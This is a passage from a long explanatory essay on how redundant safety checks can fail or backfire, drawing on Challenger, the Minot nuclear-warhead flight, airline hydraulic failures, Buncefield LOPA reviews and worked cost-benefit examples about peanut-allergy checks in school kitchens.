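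Nobody outside the security services could say which curve was right, because there were no public data on how strong these effects were. Bunn added that a site that expands its force in a hurry may overwork its existing guards, rush background checks or hold down pay, and interviews suggested that all three were happening at some US plants. He concluded that Sagan had given a warning but had not made a case against hiring more guards.

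He also questioned whether a single percentage can describe effectiveness. A force that reliably defeats three attackers may have no chance against ten, so extra guards who add almost nothing against a small attack may be essential against a large one. Similarly, a check such as a test strip may add little when dishes are plainly labelled but a great deal when they are mislabelled.

Bunn proposed settling the question with data from mock attacks, fought with equipment like that used in laser tag. But he recognised that guards know when an exercise is under way, so they have little opportunity to shirk. The results would therefore tend to overstate how well large forces perform on an ordinary night.

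Others found Sagan's argument less convincing. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought redundancy had little relevance to protecting nuclear sites, and Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

### Simulating the backfire

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) turns Sagan's three mechanisms into equations to test whether they could reduce security. An earlier conference version starts with a site that has eight guards and needs ten. The site's managers keep hiring while security seems too low, and without side effects they reach their target.

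Common-mode error made the system in the model backfire. A larger guard force contained more infiltrators, and the chance of infiltration rose sharply when the force outgrew the managers' ability to supervise it. Infiltrators strengthened the attackers, so the site needed still more guards. Security improved for a while, then fell before it reached the target. The managers responded by hiring more guards until they reached their budget limit. Security did not collapse when they expanded supervision along with the force.

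Ghaffarzadegan concluded that shirking alone wastes effort but doesn't cause a backfire, although it made the damage from infiltration worse. That depends on how many guards managers can hire. The model assumes that guards drop to 70% effectiveness when the force is 20% larger than needed and to 55% when it is twice as large. If a site needs ten guards, twelve therefore do the work of 8.4, and twenty do the work of 11. A site that could afford twelve but not twenty would be better off with ten.

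The simulated managers overcompensated, opening more risky facilities when security seemed good and cutting back when it seemed poor. On its own, this did not lower security, and it reduced the damage from infiltration. But over a longer period, the managers kept expanding until the site was vulnerable to infiltration, no matter how weak the attackers were at the start.

These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, which were not based on data about real guards. One assumption favours the managers, who learn the true state of security after about six months and adjust to it. At a real site, attacks are so rare that managers might never find out. We can therefore learn little from the simulation about false security, where the belief stays wrong. Ghaffarzadegan also reports that Carroll, another of Sagan's respondents, thought the most important effect of redundancy was that it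 makes us feel safe.

### Do people take more risk when they feel protected?

Sagan's evidence for overcompensation includes research on childproof caps for aspirin bottles. He wrote that laws requiring the caps had increased child poisonings because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004), by the design researcher Don Norman, makes a similar claim, without data, that people drive faster when seat belts are added to cars.

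Researchers disagree about whether safety measures make people less careful. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that US drivers had responded to car safety rules by driving less carefully, so the rules saved almost none of the lives they should have. Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) found that belt use reduced US road deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belts made drivers more careless. Esmaeilikia and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether cycle helmets encourage risky behaviour. Eighteen did not support the idea, and the only two that clearly did came from the same laboratory.

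Child-resistant caps have a better record than Sagan's example suggests. Rodgers (1996) linked child-resistant packaging on prescription medicines to a substantial fall in deaths among young children. We therefore can't assume that people always cancel out added protection by taking less care.

Organisations may be more prone to overcompensation than cyclists because they can do it on purpose. A manager who reads that a new check cuts risk tenfold can plan to raise output accordingly. This need not be reckless, because if the check really does cut the joint miss rate tenfold, the organisation could handle nine times as many dangerous cases and still cause slightly less harm than before.

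Added checks can leave people less safe if they overestimate the benefit and take more risk in response. In the earlier example, a second label reader lowered the share of peanut dishes getting through from 8.9% to 6.4%, not to the 0.8% predicted by multiplying the miss rates. Suppose the school then serves twice as many dishes containing peanut. It believes the child's risk has fallen by about 80%, when the risk has actually risen by 44%. A 39% increase in peanut dishes would have cancelled the second reader's benefit.

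### The second O-ring

Sagan's main case of overcompensation is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. The joint had two rings, and engineers listed the second as a backup for the first. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned about the cold. Their four senior managers at first supported a postponement. According to Sagan, they all changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring.

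One of the managers later recalled that they had considered whether the first ring would seal, then asked what would happen if the engineers' worry was justified: "And the answer was, the secondary O-ring would seat." They failed to consider that the cold would affect both rings.

The official inquiry instead stressed the pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to treat warning signs as normal. Sagan rejected the inquiry's explanation because officials knew about the cold and discussed it under the existing safety rules. He thought Vaughan's account didn't explain why people failed to ask for more time. But all three explanations could be true. Pressure to launch may explain why the managers wanted a reason to go ahead, and they found one in the second ring.

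The manager's recollection is good evidence that the backup influenced the decision, though it can't show that the launch would have been postponed without the backup. Downer describes a less certain case, the 1988 crash of an Airbus A320 at an air show in Habsheim, France. Some commentators claimed that the pilot had flown too slowly because he trusted the computer to rescue him, but the pilot blamed a faulty altimeter.

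### Failures that were supposed to be impossible

Redundancy can also lead an organisation to neglect other protection. On 24 June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean when volcanic ash clogged them. They restarted after the aircraft glided out of the ash cloud, and the crew landed safely at Jakarta. According to Downer, the industry had considered losing all engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault.

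In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, with backup pumps and different sources of power. Shrapnel cut all three. The aviation community had thought a triple failure was impossible, so nobody had trained the crew for one. The crew managed some control by varying the power of the two remaining engines, and saved some of the passengers.

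In both cases, people trusted the backups and so did not train the crew for what to do if they failed, which removed a further safeguard. That training costs little compared with a fourth engine, and it does not require anyone to foresee ash or shrapnel, because the pilots only need to know how to fly an aircraft that has lost all its engines or all its hydraulics.

Downer does not condemn redundancy. Airliners are about as safe as regulators predict, but he credits this mostly to experience with earlier aircraft, which new designs have to resemble closely. Fields with newer technology and fewer past accidents to learn from have to rely much more on the calculations.

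### Disbelieving the alarm

Norman describes a pilot whose instruments showed all three engines failing. The pilot decided this couldn't be happening because the odds were one in a million. Norman replies that this was the one case in a million, and that with about seven million flights a year, such an event isn't nearly rare enough to dismiss.

The pilot's reasoning was sound except for the estimate of how often all three engines fail. Suppose instruments falsely report a triple engine failure on one flight in 100,000. If real triple failures occur on one flight in a million, only one such alarm in 11 is real, and an instrument fault is much more likely. But if some shared cause makes all three engines fail on one flight in 10,000, 10 alarms in 11 are real. The pilot's conclusion depends on whether the engines fail independently, and the alarm is evidence that they may not.

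Downer reports a shared cause of this kind. Staff who serviced a Lockheed L-1011 left the seals out of the oil lines on all three engines, so all three leaked. Assuming that the engines were independent would have led a pilot to dismiss the only warning that they weren't.

Even if only one alarm in 11 is real, the crew should usually prepare for a real failure while they investigate, because preparing takes little effort and being unprepared could kill everyone on board.

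People can also have more reasonable grounds for disbelieving a check. In 1989 a British Midland pilot shut down the wrong engine before a crash at Kegworth, in England. The vibration gauges would have shown him the mistake, but he disregarded them because such gauges had a reputation for being unreliable. Adding more instruments of the same quality would not have helped, because he would have ignored those too.

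### Six nuclear warheads

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that everyone involved thought were in storage. The crew believed all 12 cruise missiles under the wings carried harmless payloads. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) lists four groups at Minot that should have caught the mistake.

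| Group | What it had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Crew opening the storage facility | Verify every weapon before any other work began | Did not verify the weapons properly |
| Convoy crew | Verify the payloads before towing the missiles | Did not follow the procedure |
| Aircraft's crew chief | Verify the payloads before accepting them | Did not follow the procedure |
| Bomber's crew | Check every missile before flight | Looked at one missile |

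Major General Douglas Raaberg led the Air Force's own inquiry and interviewed more than 70 witnesses. In *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* (2007), he found that the bomber's radar navigator had checked only one missile, under the right wing, where the payloads were harmless. All six warheads were under the left wing, so checking one missile on each side would have revealed them.

The error began when the munitions squadron decided to send a different set of six missiles and the change did not reach the documents that people used each day. Staff ignored the signed weekly schedule and worked from slides prepared by a very junior airman. Raaberg wrote that, from the squadron commander down, "they all assumed the other was doing their job".

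The checks themselves had also weakened. The initial verification should have taken about 45 minutes, but crews had begun hooking up the trailer before it was finished. Signs and orange cones had once marked missiles without warheads, but by 2007 a sheet of paper had replaced them. Crews had stopped signing for serial numbers at each handover, and some crew members did not think that "verify" meant going to look. Outside inspectors had missed all of this. Norman calls part of this pattern the dedicated worker problem, in which the people keenest to finish a job find ways around safety rules that slow it down.

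Repetition may have made the crews even less attentive. By the end of August, they had sent more than 200 missiles to Barksdale, according to the Sun Journal. Anyone who believed the missiles were harmless had little reason to check, and that one belief was enough to make all four groups' checks fail.

The Minot incident fits Sagan's account of shirking, but it doesn't prove that having four checks caused people to skip them. The Defense Science Board put more weight on the military's declining attention to nuclear weapons since the Cold War, which could have weakened a single check too. The procedure could also still work when people followed it, as the convoy crew at Barksdale did when they found the warheads.

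The Air Force responded in part with more scrutiny. About three and a half years after the incident, the Defense Science Board reviewed the results and recommended fewer inspections, according to Kristensen's *Defense Science Board*.

### Three lines of defence in banks

At British banks, for example, whole departments served as checks. Many banks divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defence. The staff who do the business manage its risks, specialist risk and compliance teams oversee them, and internal auditors review both. Regulators had encouraged this arrangement.

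The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards examined banks' "three lines of defence" model after a series of scandals. Its report, *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), concluded that the three lines had created a misplaced sense of security. They had blurred responsibilities and diluted accountability, and the risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the standing to challenge the people who brought in the money. Much of the work had become box-ticking.

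The politicians reached this conclusion after hearing a great deal of evidence, but they did not compare the performance of banks with and without three lines. Their explanation is still specific enough to use elsewhere. If reviewers are afraid to overrule the people they review, their approval adds hardly any protection.

### What to look for

False confidence is hard to notice from inside an organisation, but reports, minutes and logs can show signs of it. A common sign is a safety report that gives the number of checks but not how often they fail together. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspected that the mistake got through partly because there were so many reviewers. That is a guess, but the number of reviewers clearly didn't guarantee that the mistake would be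 found. When a report gives such a figure, it helps to ask how many of the reviewers had the information and the assignment needed to find that particular mistake.

Another way to check is to ask who should have caught a recent miss. If each person names somebody else, or everyone answers "the process", nobody owns the result. A person named on a form doesn't own it either if they could not have stopped the work. At Minot, the Defense Science Board found significant confusion about who had the authority to move nuclear weapons, and the banking commission found similar confusion between departments.

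A long run of approvals with no rejections deserves a closer look, though it may be innocent. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of errors and has approved 1,000 items in a row. If one item in 100 contained an error, the reviewer should have rejected about nine, and the chance of rejecting none would be roughly one in 8,000. Either errors are much rarer than that or the reviewer isn't checking. If only one item in 1,000 contained an error, a clean run would happen about 40% of the time and would mean little. The crews at Minot, who had already sent off more than 200 missiles, could have built up such a record whether or not they looked at the payloads. The quickest way to find out whether a reviewer is checking is to plant a harmless error.

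Logs show how people treat alarms. An entry that reads "sensor fault" should include who examined the sensor and what was wrong with it. If staff regularly close alarms because they think a real failure is too unlikely, they are reasoning like Norman's pilot. Several backups raising the alarm at once should get more attention than one, because a shared cause would set them off together.

The most direct evidence is that people cite a check as their reason for taking more risk, such as raising a production target, shortening a deadline, launching in colder weather, or cancelling a training course. The *Challenger* managers relied on the second O-ring this way, and DHS relied on its other layers when it changed the rule on shoes. Such a decision can be right, but whoever makes it should be able to show that the check works under the new conditions. The *Challenger* managers had no test of the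 second ring at that morning's temperature.

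## Deciding whether to add, change or remove a check

An organisation that has tested its stack knows roughly how many dangerous cases get through, and can work out what a further check would be worth. Over a year:

value = dangerous cases × new-catch rate × harm per case − running cost − cost of false alarms − harm from weakening other checks

The new-catch rate is the share of all dangerous cases that only the new check would stop. Seeded errors can be used to measure it. The last term covers any effort the new check takes away from the other checks and any extra risk people accept because the new check is there. The formula does not include the new check's own miss rate.

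### Two candidates

The company that runs the school's kitchen also cooks for many other schools. Suppose its kitchens prepare 102,000 dishes a year for children with a peanut allergy, and 2,000 of these contain peanut by mistake. Staff read the labels, and a menu program searches the ingredient lists. To test the two checks together, the company plants 1,000 dishes that contain peanut, and 40 get past both. At that rate, the company expects about 80 of the 2,000 real mistakes to reach a child each year.

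Candidate A is a program that photographs each packet and reads the label. Candidate B is a crude test strip. On their own, A misses 8% of the planted dishes and B misses 50%. However, B catches 18 of the 40 dishes that got through the existing checks, while A catches only four, because the labels for the other 36 did not mention peanut.

To compare benefits with costs, the company has to put a price on harm. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publishes figures for this. Its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives £530 for a minor case with up to a week's absence. Suppose a missed peanut dish does £5,000 of harm on average, because most do little harm and a few could kill. Suppose also that each false alarm costs £10, the price of a replacement meal.

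| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Misses alone | 8% | 50% |
| New catches in the test | 4 | 18 |
| New catches a year | 8 | 36 |
| Harm avoided | £40,000 | £180,000 |
| Running cost | £5,000 | £60,000 |
| False alarms a year | 500 | 2,000 |
| Cost of false alarms | £5,000 | £20,000 |
| Value | £30,000 | £100,000 |

B is the better buy on these figures, but that could change if it cost more to run or stopped more safe dishes. A would be better if B cost more than £130,000 a year to run, and above £160,000 B would not be worth having. B currently stops 2% of safe dishes. If it stopped 9%, A and B would be equally good value.

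The choice also depends on how much harm a missed dish does. If the average were £2,000, adding A would be worth £6,000 and adding B would lose £8,000. B is the better choice only if the average is above £2,500, and neither is worth adding if it is below £1,250.

The counts of new catches are also small, so the value of each check is uncertain. If we take the 40 missed dishes as given, the 95% confidence interval for A's value is about £1,000 to £85,000, and for B's it is £37,000 to £166,000. B almost certainly catches more of what the stack misses, but we can be less sure that it is the better value.

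These figures assume that the kitchen staff work as carefully as before. If the strip made them less careful with labels, they might let through another ten dishes in every 1,000. The strip would stop about five of those, so its net gain would fall from 18 dishes per 1,000 to 13. B would then be worth £50,000, half the original figure. The strip would do no good if the staff let through about 36 more dishes per 1,000 than before, nearly doubling the number that get past them.

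The company could buy both. If B catches two of the four dishes that A would have caught, A adds four new catches a year instead of eight. Those four are worth £20,000 and A's costs are £10,000, so A would still pay for itself.

### How false alarms accumulate

A stack stops a safe case if any one of its checks objects. If n independent checks each wrongly stop a share f of safe cases, then:

safe cases stopped = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

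With f = 5%, five checks stop 22.6% of safe cases. The table applies this to the company's 100,000 safe dishes and 2,000 peanut dishes, assuming the company starts with no checks and adds independent ones that each miss 10% of peanut dishes.

| Check | False alarms it adds | Peanut dishes it adds | False alarms per peanut dish |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 5,000 | 1,800 | 3 |
| Second | 4,750 | 180 | 26 |
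| Third | 4,510 | 18 | 250 |
| Fourth | 4,290 | 1.8 | 2,400 |
| Fifth | 4,070 | 0.18 | 23,000 |

Each check catches a tenth as many peanut dishes as the one before it but raises nearly as many false alarms. At £10 per false alarm, the fifth check's false alarms cost about £40,000 a year, and it catches one peanut dish every five or six years.

A stack of similar checks may stop fewer safe dishes, only 5% here if all five checks object to exactly the same ones. But checks that share false alarms may well miss the same unsafe dishes too. Checks that differ protect better, though together they can stop more safe dishes, up to 25% here if no two ever object to the same one.

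The company could retest any dish that sets off an alarm before throwing it away. That reduces the waste, but the retest can also clear a dangerous dish.

### How a safeguard earns credit

Chemical engineers often use layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether a plant needs another safeguard. The analyst takes one way an accident could start, estimates how often that will happen, and multiplies that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure.

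Suppose a fuel tank's level gauge fails once every ten years, and a separate alarm, with an operator to answer it, fails to prevent an overflow one time in ten. The tank will then overflow about once every 100 years. If the company will accept at most one overflow every 10,000 years, it needs another safeguard that fails at most one time in 100.

Because the method multiplies, the result depends heavily on which safeguards the analyst may include. UK fuel depots received detailed rules on this after December 2005, when a petrol tank at Buncefield, north of London, overflowed and the vapour exploded. In *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the Process Safety Leadership Group (2009) said that a safeguard must be effective, independent and auditable.

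An effective safeguard detects the danger, selects a response and carries it out in time. A high-level alarm isn't enough, because a person or device still has to stop the flow. An independent safeguard shares nothing with the other safeguards or with the failure that started the trouble. If two alarms share a sensor, an operator or a valve, the analyst counts them as one. An auditable safeguard is one that staff can keep testing to make sure it still works.

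The group allowed a more detailed analysis that requires only "sufficient" independence, but the analyst then has to study how each part could fail. If the tank's ordinary control system causes the problem, the analyst can credit another function of the same system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

The group was wary of people checking each other. It asked analysts to explain why a checker would notice an error that the first person had not, and to answer separately for each kind of error. Take an operator who has to open a valve:

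- If he forgets to open it, he may never call the checker, because finishing the job is what prompts the check.
- If he opens the wrong valve and shows the checker which one to inspect, she will only confirm that it is open.
- If he opens the right valve partway, she needs to be able to see something that he could not.

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) limits how much risk reduction a company can claim for its checks. A check gets no credit unless the analyst can justify that credit, and informal checks get almost none, even though the group accepted that they may reduce risk. A score of zero is therefore a reason not to rely on a check, but it isn't enough reason to remove it.

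### Safeguards counted twice

Before the group published those rules, HSE asked its laboratory to review the LOPA studies that depots had submitted after Buncefield. Chambers, Wilday and Turner received 15 studies and examined seven in detail for *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (2009). They relied on what the companies had written and did not investigate the sites.

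Eleven of the 15 depots depended on two alarms, one from the tank's usual gauge and one from a separate high-level sensor. An operator had to respond to both. Many of the studies failed to show that the safeguards were independent, and the detailed reviews found several kinds of double-counting.

| Company | What the study counted | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A | Low staffing, in two separate probabilities | The same fact lowered the risk twice |
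| B | Two alarm systems | Both used the same controller |
| C | Alarms and an automatic shutdown | They appeared to share a controller |
| E | Two alarms | The same operator apparently answered both |
| G | A gauge failure as the cause, and the gauge's alarm as a safeguard | The failure would disable the alarm |

Company G also claimed credit for staff training and for its fire alarm and emergency procedures. Together these claims cut its calculated risk tenfold, and the reviewers suggested removing both. Company B's study had other problems besides the shared controller. When the reviewers replaced several of its figures with more realistic ones, they got an accident rate about 20 times higher than the company's figure.

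Many figures came straight from a published standard, with no evidence that they suited the site. Only one study tested how much its conclusion depended on its assumptions. The company choosing between A and B did the same kind of test when it varied the cost, false alarms and harm.

The errors may have done less damage than expected, because most of the consultants who wrote the studies recommended better overfill protection anyway. Chambers and colleagues thought this recommendation was sensible given the problems they had found. But in three of the 15 studies, the consultants concluded that the existing safeguards were good enough, and mistakes in those studies could have left a depot without protection it needed.

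Some of the same problems returned in the new studies that depots submitted after the 2009 rules. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes a study in which a second operator measured the fuel in a tank to confirm the first operator's gauge reading. The study gave each operator an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and multiplied the two rates to get 1 in a million. HSE's specialists considered even 1 in 1,000 very low for one operator, and said that people working together at the same site are likely to depend on each other.

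Under the nuclear handbook's equations, even if 1 in 1,000 is right for each operator, the joint rate would be about 51 in a million with low dependence and about 500 in a million with high dependence. Chambers and Pearson also warned that when two databases give an identical failure rate, one figure may have been copied from the other. If so, an analyst who treats them as two sources counts the same evidence twice.

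### Other ways to reduce the risk

Adding another check is only one way to spend the money. Each option below changes a different part of the stack or of the danger it guards against.

| Option | At a fuel depot | In the school kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Add an unlike check | Automatic shut-off as well as alarms | Test strip |
| Separate existing checks | Give each alarm its own controller and operator | Base the menu program on laboratory tests |
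| Strengthen the best check | Test its sensor more often | Train staff to read labels better |
| Reduce the hazard | Build tanks that cannot produce a large vapour cloud | Use suppliers that test for peanut |
| Remove a check | Drop an alarm that repeats another | Drop a second label reader |

Separating checks makes sense when most joint misses come from one shared part. After Buncefield, investigators recommended adding automatic overfill protection that was "physically and electrically separate" from the tank's gauge, according to UKOPA (2008), the UK pipeline operators' association. In the kitchens, a menu program that no longer relied on the manufacturer's recipe file could catch some of the 36 dishes whose labels didn't mention peanut.

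Strengthening the best check helps only if it then catches cases that all the others miss. Perfect label reading would catch just four of the 40 dishes, the same four as candidate A. Similarly, Yang's extra rules improved the rule set but not the stack.

A strong check helps more than several weak ones against an intelligent attacker. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) argues that such an attacker can find the weakest point of each layer, so a skilled one may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. More layers also make a system harder to understand and give an attacker more interactions to exploit. A commenter, zeshen, objected that safety engineers don't see this as a choice between one good barrier and many poor ones, because even a good barrier needs a backup. OscarD replied that money spent on extra layers can't be used to strengthen the existing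 ones. The need for a backup is a good reason not to depend on one barrier, but a limited budget still forces a choice between adding layers and strengthening existing ones.

Reducing the hazard is attractive because nobody has to catch anything. It helps most when it removes cases the stack misses. Suppose the company bans every product that lists peanut on the label. That would remove nearly all of the 2,000 dangerous dishes, but the stack was already catching most of them. The 72 dishes a year with undeclared peanut would remain, and the label-based checks would miss them all. The joint miss rate would rise from 4% to 100%, even though slightly fewer peanut dishes would reach children.

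Suppliers that test their products might halve the amount of undeclared peanut. That would prevent about 36 missed dishes a year, as many as the test strip, without adding false alarms. Their products would be better value than B if they cost less than £80,000 extra.

A safer design can also limit the harm from a miss. The Process Safety Leadership Group's rules do not apply to tanks whose overflow arrangements prevent a vapour cloud from forming, although petrol spilled from such a tank could still burn or pollute the ground. Company C filled its tanks from rail cars, which Chambers and colleagues thought made a large spill less likely.

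### Reasons to keep a weak check

UK safety law favours adding a measure even when its costs are somewhat higher than its benefits. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that an employer must take it unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate. The courts set out this test in a 1949 case involving the National Coal Board. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view, states it as a formula. A measure is not worth taking if:

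cost / benefit > disproportion factor

The disproportion factor is above 1 and depends on the circumstances. Suppose again that a missed peanut dish does £2,000 of harm on average. Candidate B would then cost £80,000 a year and bring a benefit of £72,000, so its cost would be about 1.1 times its benefit. It would fail under the ordinary formula but pass with a disproportion factor of 2.

Even without such a factor, a weak check can be justified if a miss would be catastrophic. Suppose a plant faces a dangerous case once every ten years, its stack misses 1% of such cases, and a miss would do £10 billion of damage. The expected loss is £10 million a year. Adding a check that caught only 5% of those misses would save an average of £500,000 a year.

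This reasoning can justify almost any check, though, because multiplying a guess by £10 billion gives a large number. Nobody can measure that 5% without a very large test. The plant's managers should consider what else they could do with the £500,000. A smaller tank or a safer chemical may reduce the loss much more.

A check may also deter people. Searching every bag at an entrance may persuade somebody to leave a weapon at home, even if the guards never find one. A seeded test cannot measure this, because it counts only cases that reach the check. OscarD adds that a weak layer can delay an attacker or reveal that an attack is under way, giving other defences time to respond. An organisation that keeps a check for these reasons should look for evidence of these effects, such as fewer attempts after the check began or attackers who gave up partway.

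Finally, the test may have lacked the cases the check is good at. If a check catches none of the 40 missed dishes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 7.5% on the share of similar misses it would catch, or six dishes a year. It might do better against dangers the test didn't include. For example, the teacher at the table may be the only person who sees another child swap plates with the allergic one. A check that seems useless in a test is therefore worth re-examining if it works differently from the others.

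### Removing a check safely

Before removing a check, the organisation should find out why somebody added it, whether the law requires it, and whether it does another job. It can then run a trial in stages:

1. Run a seeded test and count the check's new catches.
2. Tell the other checkers not to rely on it, but leave it running out of their sight. Let a supervisor act on its alarms, so that nobody comes to harm, and record what the others missed.
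3. Remove it at a few randomly chosen sites and keep it at the rest. Continue planting errors at both.
4. Decide beforehand which results would bring it back, and keep the equipment and trained staff until the trial ends.

The seeded test needs to be large enough to support the decision. Suppose a check has no new catches in 1,000 planted dishes. Its new-catch rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean six peanut dishes a year and £30,000 of harm. If the check costs £50,000 a year to run, the company can remove it with some confidence. If it costs £10,000, the company should run a larger test or keep the check.

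The second stage also shows whether people change their behaviour. The kitchen staff may read labels more carefully when nobody checks their work after them. If so, a trial that counted only the errors the removed check had caught would overstate the loss. The third stage helps distinguish the effect of removing the check from the effects of other changes over time, which the US children's intensive care unit could not rule out.

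For rare catastrophes, the third stage would have to run far too long to measure actual harm. If a plant cannot insert realistic test cases for these catastrophes, it should keep the check unless the check itself causes damage or the plant can replace it with something better.

### When to retest

An organisation should repeat the seeded test whenever anything in its grid of shared causes changes, such as a supplier, a software version, a procedure or the people doing the work. A near miss or a sudden change in the number of alarms is also a good reason to repeat it, because either may mean that a check has stopped working, which can happen unnoticed even when the check looks the same.

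For equipment, engineers have a simple formula for how often to look. Suppose a device fails silently λ times a year on average, and staff test it every T years. A failure will go unnoticed for half the interval on average, so:

chance that the device is not working when needed ≈ λT / 2

The formula works when λT is well below 1 and the test reveals every failure. One of the float switches in the Buncefield review had a failure rate of 0.17 a year, so with yearly testing it would be out of action about 8.5% of the time. Testing every three months would cut that to about 2%, though Chambers and colleagues pointed out that the alarm and its cabling could fail too.

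The same review found a mistake in company E's calculation for a radar gauge. The study gave the test interval as a year in the text but used a month in the formula. If the text was right, the gauge was twelve times as likely to be out of action as the company claimed.
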